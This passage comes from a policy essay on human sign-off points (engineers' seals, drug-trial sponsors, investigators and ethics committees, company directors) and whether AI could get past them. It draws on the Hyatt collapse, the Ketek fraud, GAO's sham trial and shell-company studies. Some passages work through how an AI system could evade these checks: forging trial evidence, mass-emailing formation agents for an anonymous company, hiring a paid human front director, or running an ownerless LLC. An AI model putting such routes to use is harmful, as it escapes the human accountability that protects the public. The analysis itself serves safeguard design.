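The connection was too weak even before the change, but the bureau concluded that with continuous rods it would have held that evening's load. As built, the most heavily loaded connection carried an estimated 21,400 pounds, with 18,900 from the walkways themselves and only 2,500 from the people on them, who numbered at most about 63 across both levels. Once one connection gave way, the others had too little spare strength to carry its share.

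### How the drawings got through

Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm G.C.E., sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer who worked under him, testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections. His drawings didn't show this, and they left out load information from his preliminary sketches. Havens took the connections to be finished designs that G.C.E. had already engineered.

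There were several later chances to notice the problem. When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan approved it and assured the architect that it was sound, without making the necessary calculations. A G.C.E. technician checking Havens's fabrication drawings asked about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." The firm's procedures required a detailed check of connections like these, but nobody made one. The drawings still received review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

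During construction, part of the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised that he would "personally look at every connection in the hotel." The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory. They fell about a year after the hotel was finished.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against both engineers and their firm in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days, and the board then revoked all three certificates. Gillum argued that he had no authority over Havens's employees and could not be responsible for drawings they had made. Both engineers said it was customary to leave such connections to the fabricator.

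In 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations, although it set aside one misconduct finding against Gillum because the complaint had not charged it. Under the statute then in force, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed disclaimer, which Gillum had not done. Because the duty was "non-delegable", he remained responsible for the work he gave to Duncan. Custom could not override the wording of the statute. The board did not have to show that anyone had been hurt, because the breach was complete by the time the defective design was incorporated into the building with the engineers' approval.

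The seal worked well as identification because it let the board trace the failure to a named person, even though someone else had drawn the connection and a different company had proposed the change. But it failed as certification, since the commission found that Gillum had sealed the crucial drawing without reviewing it himself or making sure that anyone else had. The seal may even have done some harm if it led Havens to treat the connections as finished.

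The disaster shows that sealed drawings can pass through a reputable firm, a fabricator, an architect and a city permit office without anyone checking the design that the seal certifies. Gillum and Duncan were qualified engineers with plenty to lose, and there was no sign that either was selling his seal. But we can't tell from one disaster how often the prospect of losing a licence makes an engineer go back and do the calculation, because in those cases there is no failure to investigate.

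### The industrial exemption

Missouri exempted a manufacturer's full-time employees from needing an engineering licence if their engineering related to making, selling or installing the company's products. Smith thought this appeared to cover a steel fabricator's staff, whether or not they were engineers. The exemption weakened Gillum's case, because the court found it inconceivable that the legislature had meant to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility for decisions made by people outside the licensing system.

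Many states have a similar rule, known as the industrial exemption. The *Model Law* counts the design of products, machines and systems as engineering if they could affect public safety, but under the exemption most people who design cars, appliances and electronics in the United States work without a licence. States also rarely require a licence for writing software. Manufacturers can still be sued over defective products, and specialised regulators approve some products, such as aircraft, but usually no individual engineer has to seal the design before production starts.

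An AI system could therefore design a machine for a manufacturer without any licensed engineer taking part, but the factory that houses the machine would usually need a sealed design. NSPE, a professional body, argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Its position binds no one, and its members would presumably benefit if more work required a licence.

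### Sealing a design that AI produced

Licensing boards have mostly treated AI as another design tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advises that neither the state's practice acts nor its rules directly ban AI software. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina board holds engineers fully responsible for their work, however much AI contributed. To demonstrate responsible charge, it tells them to keep calculations, drawings, and input and output data.

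NCEES delegates adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in August 2025. Idaho's board sent it to engineers the following January with a letter titled *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which noted that Idaho had not made the statement part of its law or rules. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that an AI system cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's judgement.

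The most detailed guidance is NSPE's ethics opinion in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which NSPE's Puerto Rico society listed among the new cases in *PE Matters* (2025). It concerns an imaginary Engineer A, whose mentor has retired and who turns to unfamiliar AI software for a report on groundwater contamination at a site the engineer has observed for over a year, and for plans to change the groundwater infrastructure there.

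Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features required by local regulations. NSPE's ethics board concluded that using AI was acceptable in itself, but that sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge was unethical. It accepted that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised Engineer A for entering the client's confidential information into the software without permission and for leaving out technical citations.

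The opinion is not quite consistent on whether the engineer had to tell the client about AI. Its discussion says the engineer should have disclosed the software because it shaped the work so much, under the duty to give credit for engineering work. Its conclusion says there is no duty to disclose unless the contract requires it, though openness is better practice.

In 1990 the ethics board allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-aided design. In a 1998 case, it considered an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to let engineers who had never designed a highway do so by clicking on "Highways". It held that an engineer could not ethically offer services on that basis. In the AI case, it compared the software to an intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the result, and accept it only after understanding it.

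By that standard, an engineer can exercise responsible charge over AI-produced work, at least when the work is small enough to follow. The engineer could specify the loads and the structural system, have the software stop at each major choice, and check the critical calculations independently. Responsible charge is harder to exercise if an AI system delivers a complete building design in one go. The engineer might verify the result carefully, but could not truthfully claim to have directed its development continuously, as Nebraska requires. Bird was in much the same position with the architect's plans.

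There is a reasonable case for accepting thorough verification instead. Duncan was involved in the walkways from the first drawings to the last review, and they still collapsed. An independent calculation of the load on each connection would have exposed the problem, whoever had drawn the plans. AI could do this check cheaply every time a drawing changed, although the G.C.E. technician's question shows that a warning helps only if the engineer takes it seriously.

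The opposing argument is that a reviewer tends to examine what is on the page, and the Hyatt drawings failed largely because of what they left out. Someone who receives a polished design may not know which assumptions to question. If AI designs were cheap, an engineer might also be tempted to seal more of them and spend less time on each, much as people who sign in bulk do in other professions. North Carolina's record-keeping advice would help a board tell a real review from a quick one, but normally only after someone has complained.

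## Clinical trials: the sponsor and the investigator

A drug trial in the United States needs the agreement of several parties, unlike an engineer's seal, which records one person's judgement. Most of those parties can withdraw their agreement after the trial has started. The sponsor, usually a drug company, takes responsibility for the whole trial. An investigator, usually a doctor, runs it at one clinic or hospital. The other parties are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an ethics committee and every participant.

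### Starting a trial

A sponsor that wants to test an unapproved drug on people first applies to the FDA. The sponsor or an authorised representative signs the cover sheet, Form FDA 1571, which names the people who will monitor the trial and review its safety. If the sponsor is a company, a human signs for it. The signer promises not to start the trial until the application takes effect, to have an ethics committee review the study, and to follow the regulations.

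The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" or allows an earlier start, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. Nobody may give the drug to a participant before then. No official has to sign an approval, so the FDA blocks a trial at this stage only if someone there spots a problem and objects.

Each investigator signs Form FDA 1572 and gives it to the sponsor. TransCelerate's *Statement of Investigator Guidance* (2015) explains that the form describes the investigator's qualifications and the site, and commits the investigator to following FDA regulations. The investigator also promises to conduct or supervise the trial personally. This resembles an engineer's responsible charge, since nurses and coordinators may do most of the work under the investigator's supervision. US rules define an investigator as an individual,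 so a company cannot be one. But the sponsor, which wants the trial to go ahead, decides whether the investigator is qualified.

An ethics committee, which American law calls an institutional review board, then examines the plan. The committee needs at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and none may have a conflict of interest with the study, as Kutz (2009) explained in *Human Subjects Research*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The members must find that the study minimises risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. They can demand changes or reject the plan, and must review the study at least once a year.

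Each participant must give informed consent. The investigator's staff explain that the product is experimental, what its risks are and what other treatments exist. The participant signs a form but may leave the trial at any time.

| Role | Can a company fill it? | How it can stop or limit the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes | Not applying, or no longer supplying the drug |
| Investigator | No | Refusing to sign, or to enrol a patient |
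| Ethics committee | A company can run it, but human members vote | Refusing or withdrawing approval |
| FDA | No, it is a government agency | Imposing a clinical hold |
| Participant | No | Refusing consent or withdrawing |

### Contractors and foreign sponsors

Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others, to handle some or all of their duties. US rules require the transfer to be in writing, and the sponsor keeps any duty the document leaves out. The contractor answers to the FDA for the duties it takes on.

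The current international standard for running trials is E6(R3), issued by ICH, a council of regulators and drug industry bodies. It appeared on 6 January 2025 and was due to take effect in the European Union that July (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*). The FDA published it in September 2025 as guidance, which is not legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*). Under the standard, sponsors and investigators may delegate work but remain ultimately responsible for it. They should supervise most closely where mistakes could hurt participants or spoil important data. Sidley Austin's *ガイドラインを正式採用* (2025), a Japanese summary of the change, highlights supervision of contractors and better data management and security in trials that use digital technology.

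The EU requires a sponsor based outside the EU to have a legal representative there, who must ensure that the sponsor meets its obligations and who receives official communications. This gives the authorities someone within reach. The representative may be a company, and a member country may accept a contact person instead if no other EU country is involved in the trial. Similarly, in the United States, if the person who signs Form 1571 neither lives nor has a place of business in the country, someone who does must countersign it.

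### The Ketek study

In 2001 the drug company Aventis began a safety study of telithromycin, an antibiotic sold as Ketek. The company planned to recruit 24,000 patients with respiratory infections at ordinary clinics and compare Ketek with an established antibiotic. Aventis hired a contract research organisation, PPD, to monitor the clinics. A commercial ethics committee, Copernicus, was responsible for protecting the participants.

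Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor who practised alone in rural Alabama, enrolled 407 patients in about three months, more than any other investigator. She had never run an FDA-regulated study before. The PPD monitor Ann Marie Cisneros testified that Aventis paid Kirkman Campbell $400 per patient and that another clinic in the same town enrolled only 12 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, 2008).

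FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Aventis's successor, Sanofi-Aventis, describes early signs of trouble at Kirkman Campbell's clinic. On their first visit, in November 2001, PPD's monitors found that Campbell's study coordinator had been writing the dates on patients' consent forms. In December Aventis let clinics enrol up to 500 patients each, ten times the original maximum, without increasing its monitoring enough to match. Aventis's auditors visited Campbell's clinic in January 2002, after 327 enrolments, and found that the staff did not know which side effects they had to report.

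By late February the monitors had good reason to suspect fraud. On many days Kirkman Campbell had enrolled ten or more patients seconds or a minute apart, often while the office was closed for lunch. The blood results were so alike that PPD thought they might come from a single sample. One patient's signature appeared to be in the coordinator's handwriting. PPD also found that the clinic had reported no side effects for the first 360 patients.

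Cisneros was worried enough to telephone Copernicus, a step monitors rarely take. She testified that the person she reached shared her concerns but preferred to wait and see what Aventis did. Aventis asked a statistician to examine the blood results. He found them unusually consistent, but one of the other two clinics he looked at showed the same pattern, so he concluded that a systematic problem was unlikely. The FDA objected that that clinic might have had the same problem.

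The statistician also checked the patients' dates of birth, because people who forge dates tend to favour certain second digits, usually 0 and 5. He found no obvious preference, only occasional repeats in the years of birth. The FDA pointed out that this test could not detect a doctor using the details of real people who had never joined the study.

Much of Aventis's response consisted of more than 125 memos added to the clinic's file, most of them after every patient had finished. Aventis submitted the study to the FDA in July 2002.

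An FDA inspector visited the clinic from 15 to 24 October 2002 for a routine check of the data and referred the case to the agency's criminal investigators, who gathered evidence that over 200 of the 407 patients had not taken part and that one did not exist, according to the FDA's notice to Kirkman Campbell about her disqualification (FDA, 2007). She pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud. In March 2004 the court sentenced her to 57 months in prison, fined her $557,251 and ordered her to repay Aventis $925,775. Yet in December 2007 the FDA was still offering her a hearing on whether she could keep receiving experimental drugs as an investigator.

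Other clinics besides Kirkman Campbell's had problems. The FDA inspected eight sites to validate the study and considered the data unreliable at four of them. One of the investigators who enrolled the most patients was on probation for gross negligence when Aventis chose him.

How much Aventis knew is disputed. Cisneros told Congress, "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it." A company spokeswoman said Aventis had run the study in good faith and the FDA had not relied on it to approve Ketek, according to FDAnews' *FDA Criticizes Sanofi-Aventis for Failing to Act on Ketek Trial*. Federal prosecutors declined to charge Aventis. Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, quoted them as saying that a conviction was highly unlikely because the FDA had approved the drug without relying on the study. The FDA approved Ketek on 1 April 2004, eight days after Kirkman Campbell was sentenced. In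 March 2007 the company removed two of Ketek's three approved uses after FDA advisers concluded that the benefits no longer justified the risks, according to Sanofi-Aventis' *Ketek (telithromycin) Dear Healthcare Professional Letter* (2007).

Kirkman Campbell's signature on Form 1572 did not prevent the fraud, and having several parties involved did not stop it quickly. PPD reported its suspicions to Aventis, its client, and Copernicus waited for Aventis. If Aventis found that an investigator was breaking the signed agreement, the law required it either to correct the problem promptly or to stop supplying the drug, remove the investigator and tell the FDA. The inspector who finally acted worked for none of them. But the system left consent forms, enrolment times and monitoring reports, which helped the FDA work out what had happened.

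### The undercover test of ethics committees

The Ketek inquiry made the House subcommittee doubt the ethics committees too, so the subcommittee asked GAO to test them, much as other investigators have tested firms that set up companies. Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO's staff invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and Adhesiabloc, a gel meant to help women heal after surgery. The plan called for surgeons to pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen, but did not specify what made up 97.5% of it.

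GAO sent the plan to three commercial ethics committees, chosen because they appeared to require little initial paperwork. Two refused to approve it, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for simpler wording in the consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none.

Coast's reviewing doctor had told colleagues that the gel was "probably very safe". Stupak said at a March 2009 hearing that the chair had voted for the study without reading the full plan (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit*, 2012). Records that Coast gave the subcommittee listed 356 proposals over five years, all approved, though Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed that count. Coast reexamined the study five months after the vote, in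 response to the subcommittee's questions, and its staff established within a few hours that it was a sham.

GAO's investigators also registered an ethics committee of their own with the US health department, with a dog named Trooper as its president. The department did not check the details, and a real company sent the committee a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. GAO did not rule on the proposal and destroyed the documents.

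Two refusals out of three is a fairly good result for committees that GAO had chosen for their light paperwork, but a sponsor needs only one approval. If every committee had a one-in-three chance of passing a dangerous plan, a sponsor who tried three would get approval about 70% of the time, and one who tried five would get it 87% of the time. Three committees are far too few to estimate the true rate, but it matters whether a committee knows about earlier refusals, because each further attempt raises the chance of approval. In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little evidence that researchers were shopping around for a favorable committee.

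Joanne Less of the FDA told the hearing that Coast's approval would not have been enough, because a real sponsor would also have needed the FDA's permission for such a risky device. GAO had avoided that step by falsely telling Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Less replied that an honest sponsor would have known the gel did not qualify for that kind of clearance. Stupak complained that this relied heavily on the sponsor's honesty.

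In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new participants in existing ones. It was then overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). Coast closed soon afterwards, having lost its clients' confidence, according to PharmaTimes' *Beleaguered Coast IRB calls it a day as clients jump ship*. This was a serious penalty, but Coast incurred it only because Congress had arranged a test.

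Federal inspections of ethics committees are still uncommon. The health department oversees about 2,300 American committees, and one of its agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, covering about 13% of the committees it regulates, according to BioPharm International's *IRBs Need More Monitoring*.

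### Where AI comes in

Sponsors now use AI to help draft trial plans, search medical records for suitable patients and analyse results. Some use models to predict how a participant would have fared without the drug, which can reduce the number of people who must receive a placebo. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency accepted AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists grade liver disease in tissue samples, for use in trials.

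Regulators have mostly asked sponsors to justify each use of AI. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug submissions gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The sponsor wants a model to choose which participants can go home instead of being observed for 24 hours. Under the draft, the sponsor should consider how far the decision depends on the model and how bad a mistake would be, then gather evidence that the model is reliable enough for that purpose. The draft does not cover software that saves staff time without affecting patients' safety or the reliability of the results. The sponsor and the investigator keep their usual duties whichever software they use.

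By February 2002, people had already noticed that enrolments at the Ketek clinic were seconds apart, and the delay came from what they did next. Better software might have flagged the clinic sooner, since this pattern is easy to detect. But an automatic alert sent only to Aventis could have resulted in another memo, while one also sent to the FDA would have been harder to ignore.

AI also makes some of the deceptions easier. GAO withdrew its plan from the two stricter committees because its staff lacked the expertise to answer their questions. One committee wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and another wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. A current AI system could probably produce convincing versions of both. Kutz noted that all of GAO's contact with the committees was by e-mail, internet or fax, and that a telephone call, a meeting or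 a site visit would have exposed the investigators. To remain a real obstacle, an ethics committee would do well to require at least one of these and to ask laboratories directly for their results.

Treating patients is the hardest step for an AI system to manage alone. It requires an investigator willing to risk prison and a medical career, staff to give the drug, and participants who agree to take it. Any of them can refuse, and a nurse or patient who is alarmed by what happens can report it.

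Kirkman Campbell invented patients' participation, and an AI system could fill in false patient forms much faster than her clinic did. Fabricated results might win approval for a drug if no inspector visits the clinic, but they can't show whether the drug works. A system whose goal was to find an effective treatment would still need people to take it.

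## Companies: the human director

The sponsor of a drug trial is usually a company, and a company needs someone to act for it. Company law therefore requires directors, and many legislatures insist that at least one be human.

Section 141 of the Delaware Code puts a corporation's affairs under a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person." California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. In Britain, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one director be human. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) confirm that companies may fill the other seats, so corporate directors can outvote the only human on the board. Parliament passed a near-total ban on corporate directors in 2015, but ministers have not brought it into force, according to Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning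 company directors*.

A British case shows what can happen when a company has no human director. One man had absolute control of a company that served as the director of a second company. According to Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall* (2006), the court held that he had never taken on the role of director of the second company himself, so he had no duty to ensure it kept proper accounts. His own company did have that duty, but a court cannot imprison a company, and its owner can form another.

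Some scholars think the human-only rule is too restrictive. A 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that it stops companies from hiring a specialist firm to serve as their whole board. In a *Hastings Law Journal* note, Daeenabi wants American corporations to have the option of AI directors alongside human and corporate ones. A specialist firm would have assets to lose if it did the job badly, whereas an AI director would have none unless the law gave it some.

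### Duties and disqualification

A director is a fiduciary, meaning someone who holds power for another's benefit. British law requires directors to promote the company's success, avoid conflicts of interest, and use reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must also exercise independent judgement, so a director who simply obeys someone else breaches this duty. Directors may delegate work to staff, advisers or software, but they must know enough about the business to supervise that work.

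Directors have these duties continuously, but a company needs its human director mainly to be formed and to stay on the register, whereas an engineer has to seal each design. Once the company is registered, the director can authorise an AI agent to buy, sell and sign contracts in its name, and the law does not require a human to look at each transaction.

The main sanction particular to directors is disqualification. A British court can ban an unfit director from managing companies for up to 15 years, with a minimum of two years if the company became insolvent. The government can also seek a ban in the public interest when the company is still solvent, and in that case there is no minimum (*Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Amiss & Ors*, The National Archives). Anyone who breaks a ban commits a crime and can become personally liable for the company's debts.

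In the first quarter of 2026, courts convicted 360 directors of filing offences, and 23 directors received bans totalling 70 years, or about three years each (Young, 2026, *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says*). A three-year ban could ruin an entrepreneur, but it has very little effect on someone who became a director for a one-off fee and never meant to run anything.

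### The man with 3,378 companies

A nominee director is a person registered as a company's director who acts on someone else's instructions. The best-known British example is Phil Crowshaw, a resident of the Channel Island of Sark. In January 1999 the High Court in Manchester disqualified him in *Official Receiver v Vass*, after a car hire firm he nominally directed collapsed with debts of £570,000. At the time, he held 1,312 other posts in UK companies.

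According to *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999), Crowshaw had lent his name to 3,378 companies for between £50 and £400 each. If he had worked 2,000 hours a year, he could have given each company about 35 minutes a year. He had broken no law by taking on so many directorships, and he offered no defence in court. He was also convicted of offences committed by a chemicals company whose actions he knew nothing about.

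Most of Sark's adults were thought to take some part in this business, which brought in perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the island's income. After the Manchester ruling, one Sark director told Piggott that fewer than 100 directors remained. Enforcement can evidently shrink the trade when the fronts live in one place and each has hundreds of entries on a public register, but enforcement is much harder when thousands of people each lend their name to a handful of companies.

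The law can also apply to a shadow director, a person whose directions the board usually follows. Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name* (2026) explains that in the leading case, *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that "real influence" is enough, even if the board is not subservient. But the definition covers only persons. If an AI system instructed a nominee, the authorities would have to find whoever ran the system and show that this person had the influence.

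### Shopping for an anonymous company

Most people who want a shell company, one with no real business, buy it from a formation agent, who files the papers and often supplies a nominee director. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards requiring that the authorities can find out who really owns a company. In practice this depends on agents asking customers for identification.

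In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents ask for identification. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to limit liability, pay less tax and keep the business confidential, and asked what identification the agent would need.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the control version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, the customer worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption. In a third, the customer worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism. Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, warned of penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

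Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of a photo document such as a passport), and 22% asked for no identification at all. The table shows results for the main international sample as shares of all emails sent, including unanswered ones.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | Agent required no identification | Agent required certified identification |
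|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Mentioned the FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Warned of penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Offered extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% |

Telling agents about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance was probably not the problem. The apparent terrorist found it harder to get an anonymous company, but the apparently corrupt official found it about as easy as the Norwegian did. In a separate American sample, mentioning enforcement by the US tax agency, the IRS, cut the share of agents requiring no identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. American agents had reason to take a threat from the IRS more seriously than agents elsewhere took one from the FATF.

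The effect of offering extra money is harder to interpret than the report's summary suggests. Fewer agents asked for certified documents, but fewer also offered a company without requiring any identification. The second drop was not statistically significant. Some agents may have lowered their standards for the money while others became suspicious and stopped answering.

The agent's location mattered more than most of the wording. A customer would have to approach an average of about 25 agents in tax havens to get one offer of an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. Tax havens had been under heavy pressure to tighten their rules. According to *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), agents there also responded to mentions of international law.

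The researchers never bought a company, so they measured what agents said they would require rather than what they would have accepted. To check whether silence was a polite refusal, they sent the agents who had not replied a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than 90% did not answer that either.

The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share of agents asking for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6% (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The two pools of agents differed, so these figures are weak evidence that compliance declined, but they show no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

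An AI agent could easily run this search, which consists of writing plausible emails and reading the replies. In the international sample, 8.4% of all emails produced an offer without identification. If each attempt were independent, 25 emails would give about an 89% chance of at least one such offer. The rule therefore does little to stop a customer who can easily email every provider, even though most providers follow it.

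A human front does raise the price when the customer looks dangerous. One American agent told the supposed terrorist that he would need someone local to "put their name on it" and open bank accounts, and that the agent would not consider doing this for less than $5,000 a month. Some people accept far less. In 2009 the authorities in Bangkok found North Korean weapons bound for Iran on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company. A New Zealand court convicted the company's nominee director, Lu Zhang, on 74 counts, but the people behind the shipment were still unknown when Findley and colleagues published their book on the experiment.

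### Identity checks in Britain

Britain's company registry, Companies House, used to accept whatever names people typed, so the register listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Since 18 November 2025, people have had to verify their identity before forming a UK company or joining the board of an existing one. Existing directors had up to a year, depending on when their company's annual confirmation statement was due. People who own or control a company must also verify their identity. Verification can be done through a government website or an authorised firm, and most people have to do it only once, according to Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025).

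By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had confirmed their identity to the registry (Geary, *Millions of directors still unverified*, 2026). A freedom of information request showed that the registry sent 983,000 warning letters between November 2025 and May 2026 (Spotlight on Corruption, *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, 2026). Most of the rest then complied, and by 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statements (Salvador, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, 2026). The registry reported that the checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data (Companies House, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy*, 2026).

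Many of the remaining companies may have invented directors. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* tried to estimate the number from public filings. The software firm found 52,397 companies that were well overdue with their confirmation statements on 1 September 2026 but had not been that late a year earlier. By 19 September, 13,401 had filed. In another 5,321, every director had verified their identity for some other company. That left 33,675 companies in which at least one director showed no sign of having verified.

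Shareflo concedes that this does not prove fraud at any particular company. Some owners had probably abandoned their businesses or put off the paperwork. The Insolvency Service, which investigates misconduct by directors, has prosecuted directors over the checks, and the first three were real people. Two had verified late, one about nine months after her deadline. The third had verified on time but let his unverified colleague carry on as a director. The court fined them between £80 and £307, plus costs, according to the agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

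An identity check proves that a director exists and matches their documents, but not that the director makes any decisions. Crowshaw would have passed the check. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use "muppets" to commit corporate fraud* (2025) predicted that the new checks would increase the number of paid fronts, because until then it had been easier and cheaper to invent a director than to hire one.

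The British non-profit describes a woman it calls Donna, who advertised on Facebook that people could earn £450 a time, up to four times, by becoming directors. Dozens responded. Donna herself had been a director of several companies, typically for a few months before a resident of the Philippines replaced her. The companies were part of a scheme to claim tax incentives improperly. The organisers hired UK directors because the tax authority, trying to stop such schemes, had limited the incentives to companies that had them.

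Graham Barrow, a specialist in financial fraud, said in November 2025 that the going rate for fronting a company was £500 and that the number of British people fronting for companies controlled from overseas had already increased significantly, according to Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*. Nobody seems to have counted these fronts since the checks began, and a successful front can't be told apart from a compliant director in the registry's figures.

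The checks still have some value. A fraudster who needs 1,000 companies can no longer make up 1,000 names and has to recruit people who might talk to the police. The registry can also spot a verified person who joins an implausible number of boards. But corporate directors were still outside the scheme in June 2026, and the government had set no date for including them. *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (Colliander, 2026) reported a warning from Shareflo's founder, Richard Thornton, that identity documents are becoming easier to forge.

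A British company would therefore cost an AI system with money to spend perhaps £500 more than the filing fee. The person fronting the company would probably not need to know that the instructions came from software.

### Companies without a human in control

Two American law professors have argued that software might not need a human front. Their arguments rely on the limited liability company (LLC), which has fewer formalities than a corporation. An LLC has owners, called members, but does not need a board of human directors, and its members can largely decide in an operating agreement how it will be run.

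Shawn Bayern set out the more radical idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A person forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act on the output of a particular piece of software. The person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The software is still not a legal person, but the LLC is, and the agreement gives the software's output legal effect, so the software can in practice own property and make contracts through the company.

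However, American statutes generally dissolve an LLC that stays without members, after 90 days under the uniform act on which many states base their laws. Bayern treats dissolution as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, and has also suggested having two LLCs own each other so that neither lacks a member. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. Legislators wrote these laws for businesses that people own, and a judge who saw an ownerless company cause harm would have good reason to read them that way.

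Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues more broadly that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, because the law seldom forbids whoever is formally in charge from following a program. This argument does not depend on the memberless LLC. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. If one state banned algorithmic control, a company could move to another that wanted its fees. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish is the greatest advantage.

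Part of this argument has held up. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners, so the federal government still lacks a general list of who controls them. The prediction about crime is more doubtful. A court can freeze a company's assets or dissolve it without finding a human controller, and prosecutors can pursue the person who started the software. Criminals can also get much the same protection from a paid nominee, without testing a new legal theory. And the company still needs a bank account and suppliers, whose identity checks might expose it.

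Neither construction matters much in practice if a legislature drops the requirement for a human manager, as bills in Delaware and Argentina would do.

### AI systems with seats and titles

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had become a voting member of its board. The fund holds the state's stakes in major companies, including the national railway. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies reserved board seats for natural persons, so SKAI's vote probably did not count as a director's vote unless a special rule for the fund allowed it. Either way, SKAI cannot pay damages or serve a ban, and the human directors remain legally responsible for the board's decisions. They would have a poor defence if they approved a bad investment only because the software voted for it.

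In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system that had started as an assistant on the government's public services website, as a minister. He said it would take over decisions on public contracts to prevent corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", but did not make Diella a minister in the ordinary sense. Rama is therefore accountable for the system, and losing bidders can still challenge the public bodies that award contracts.

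## Companies run by AI: the proposals in Delaware and Argentina

Humans still hold the legal power behind SKAI's and Diella's titles, but Delaware and Argentina are considering laws that would let software formally run a company. Delaware's choice would matter well beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

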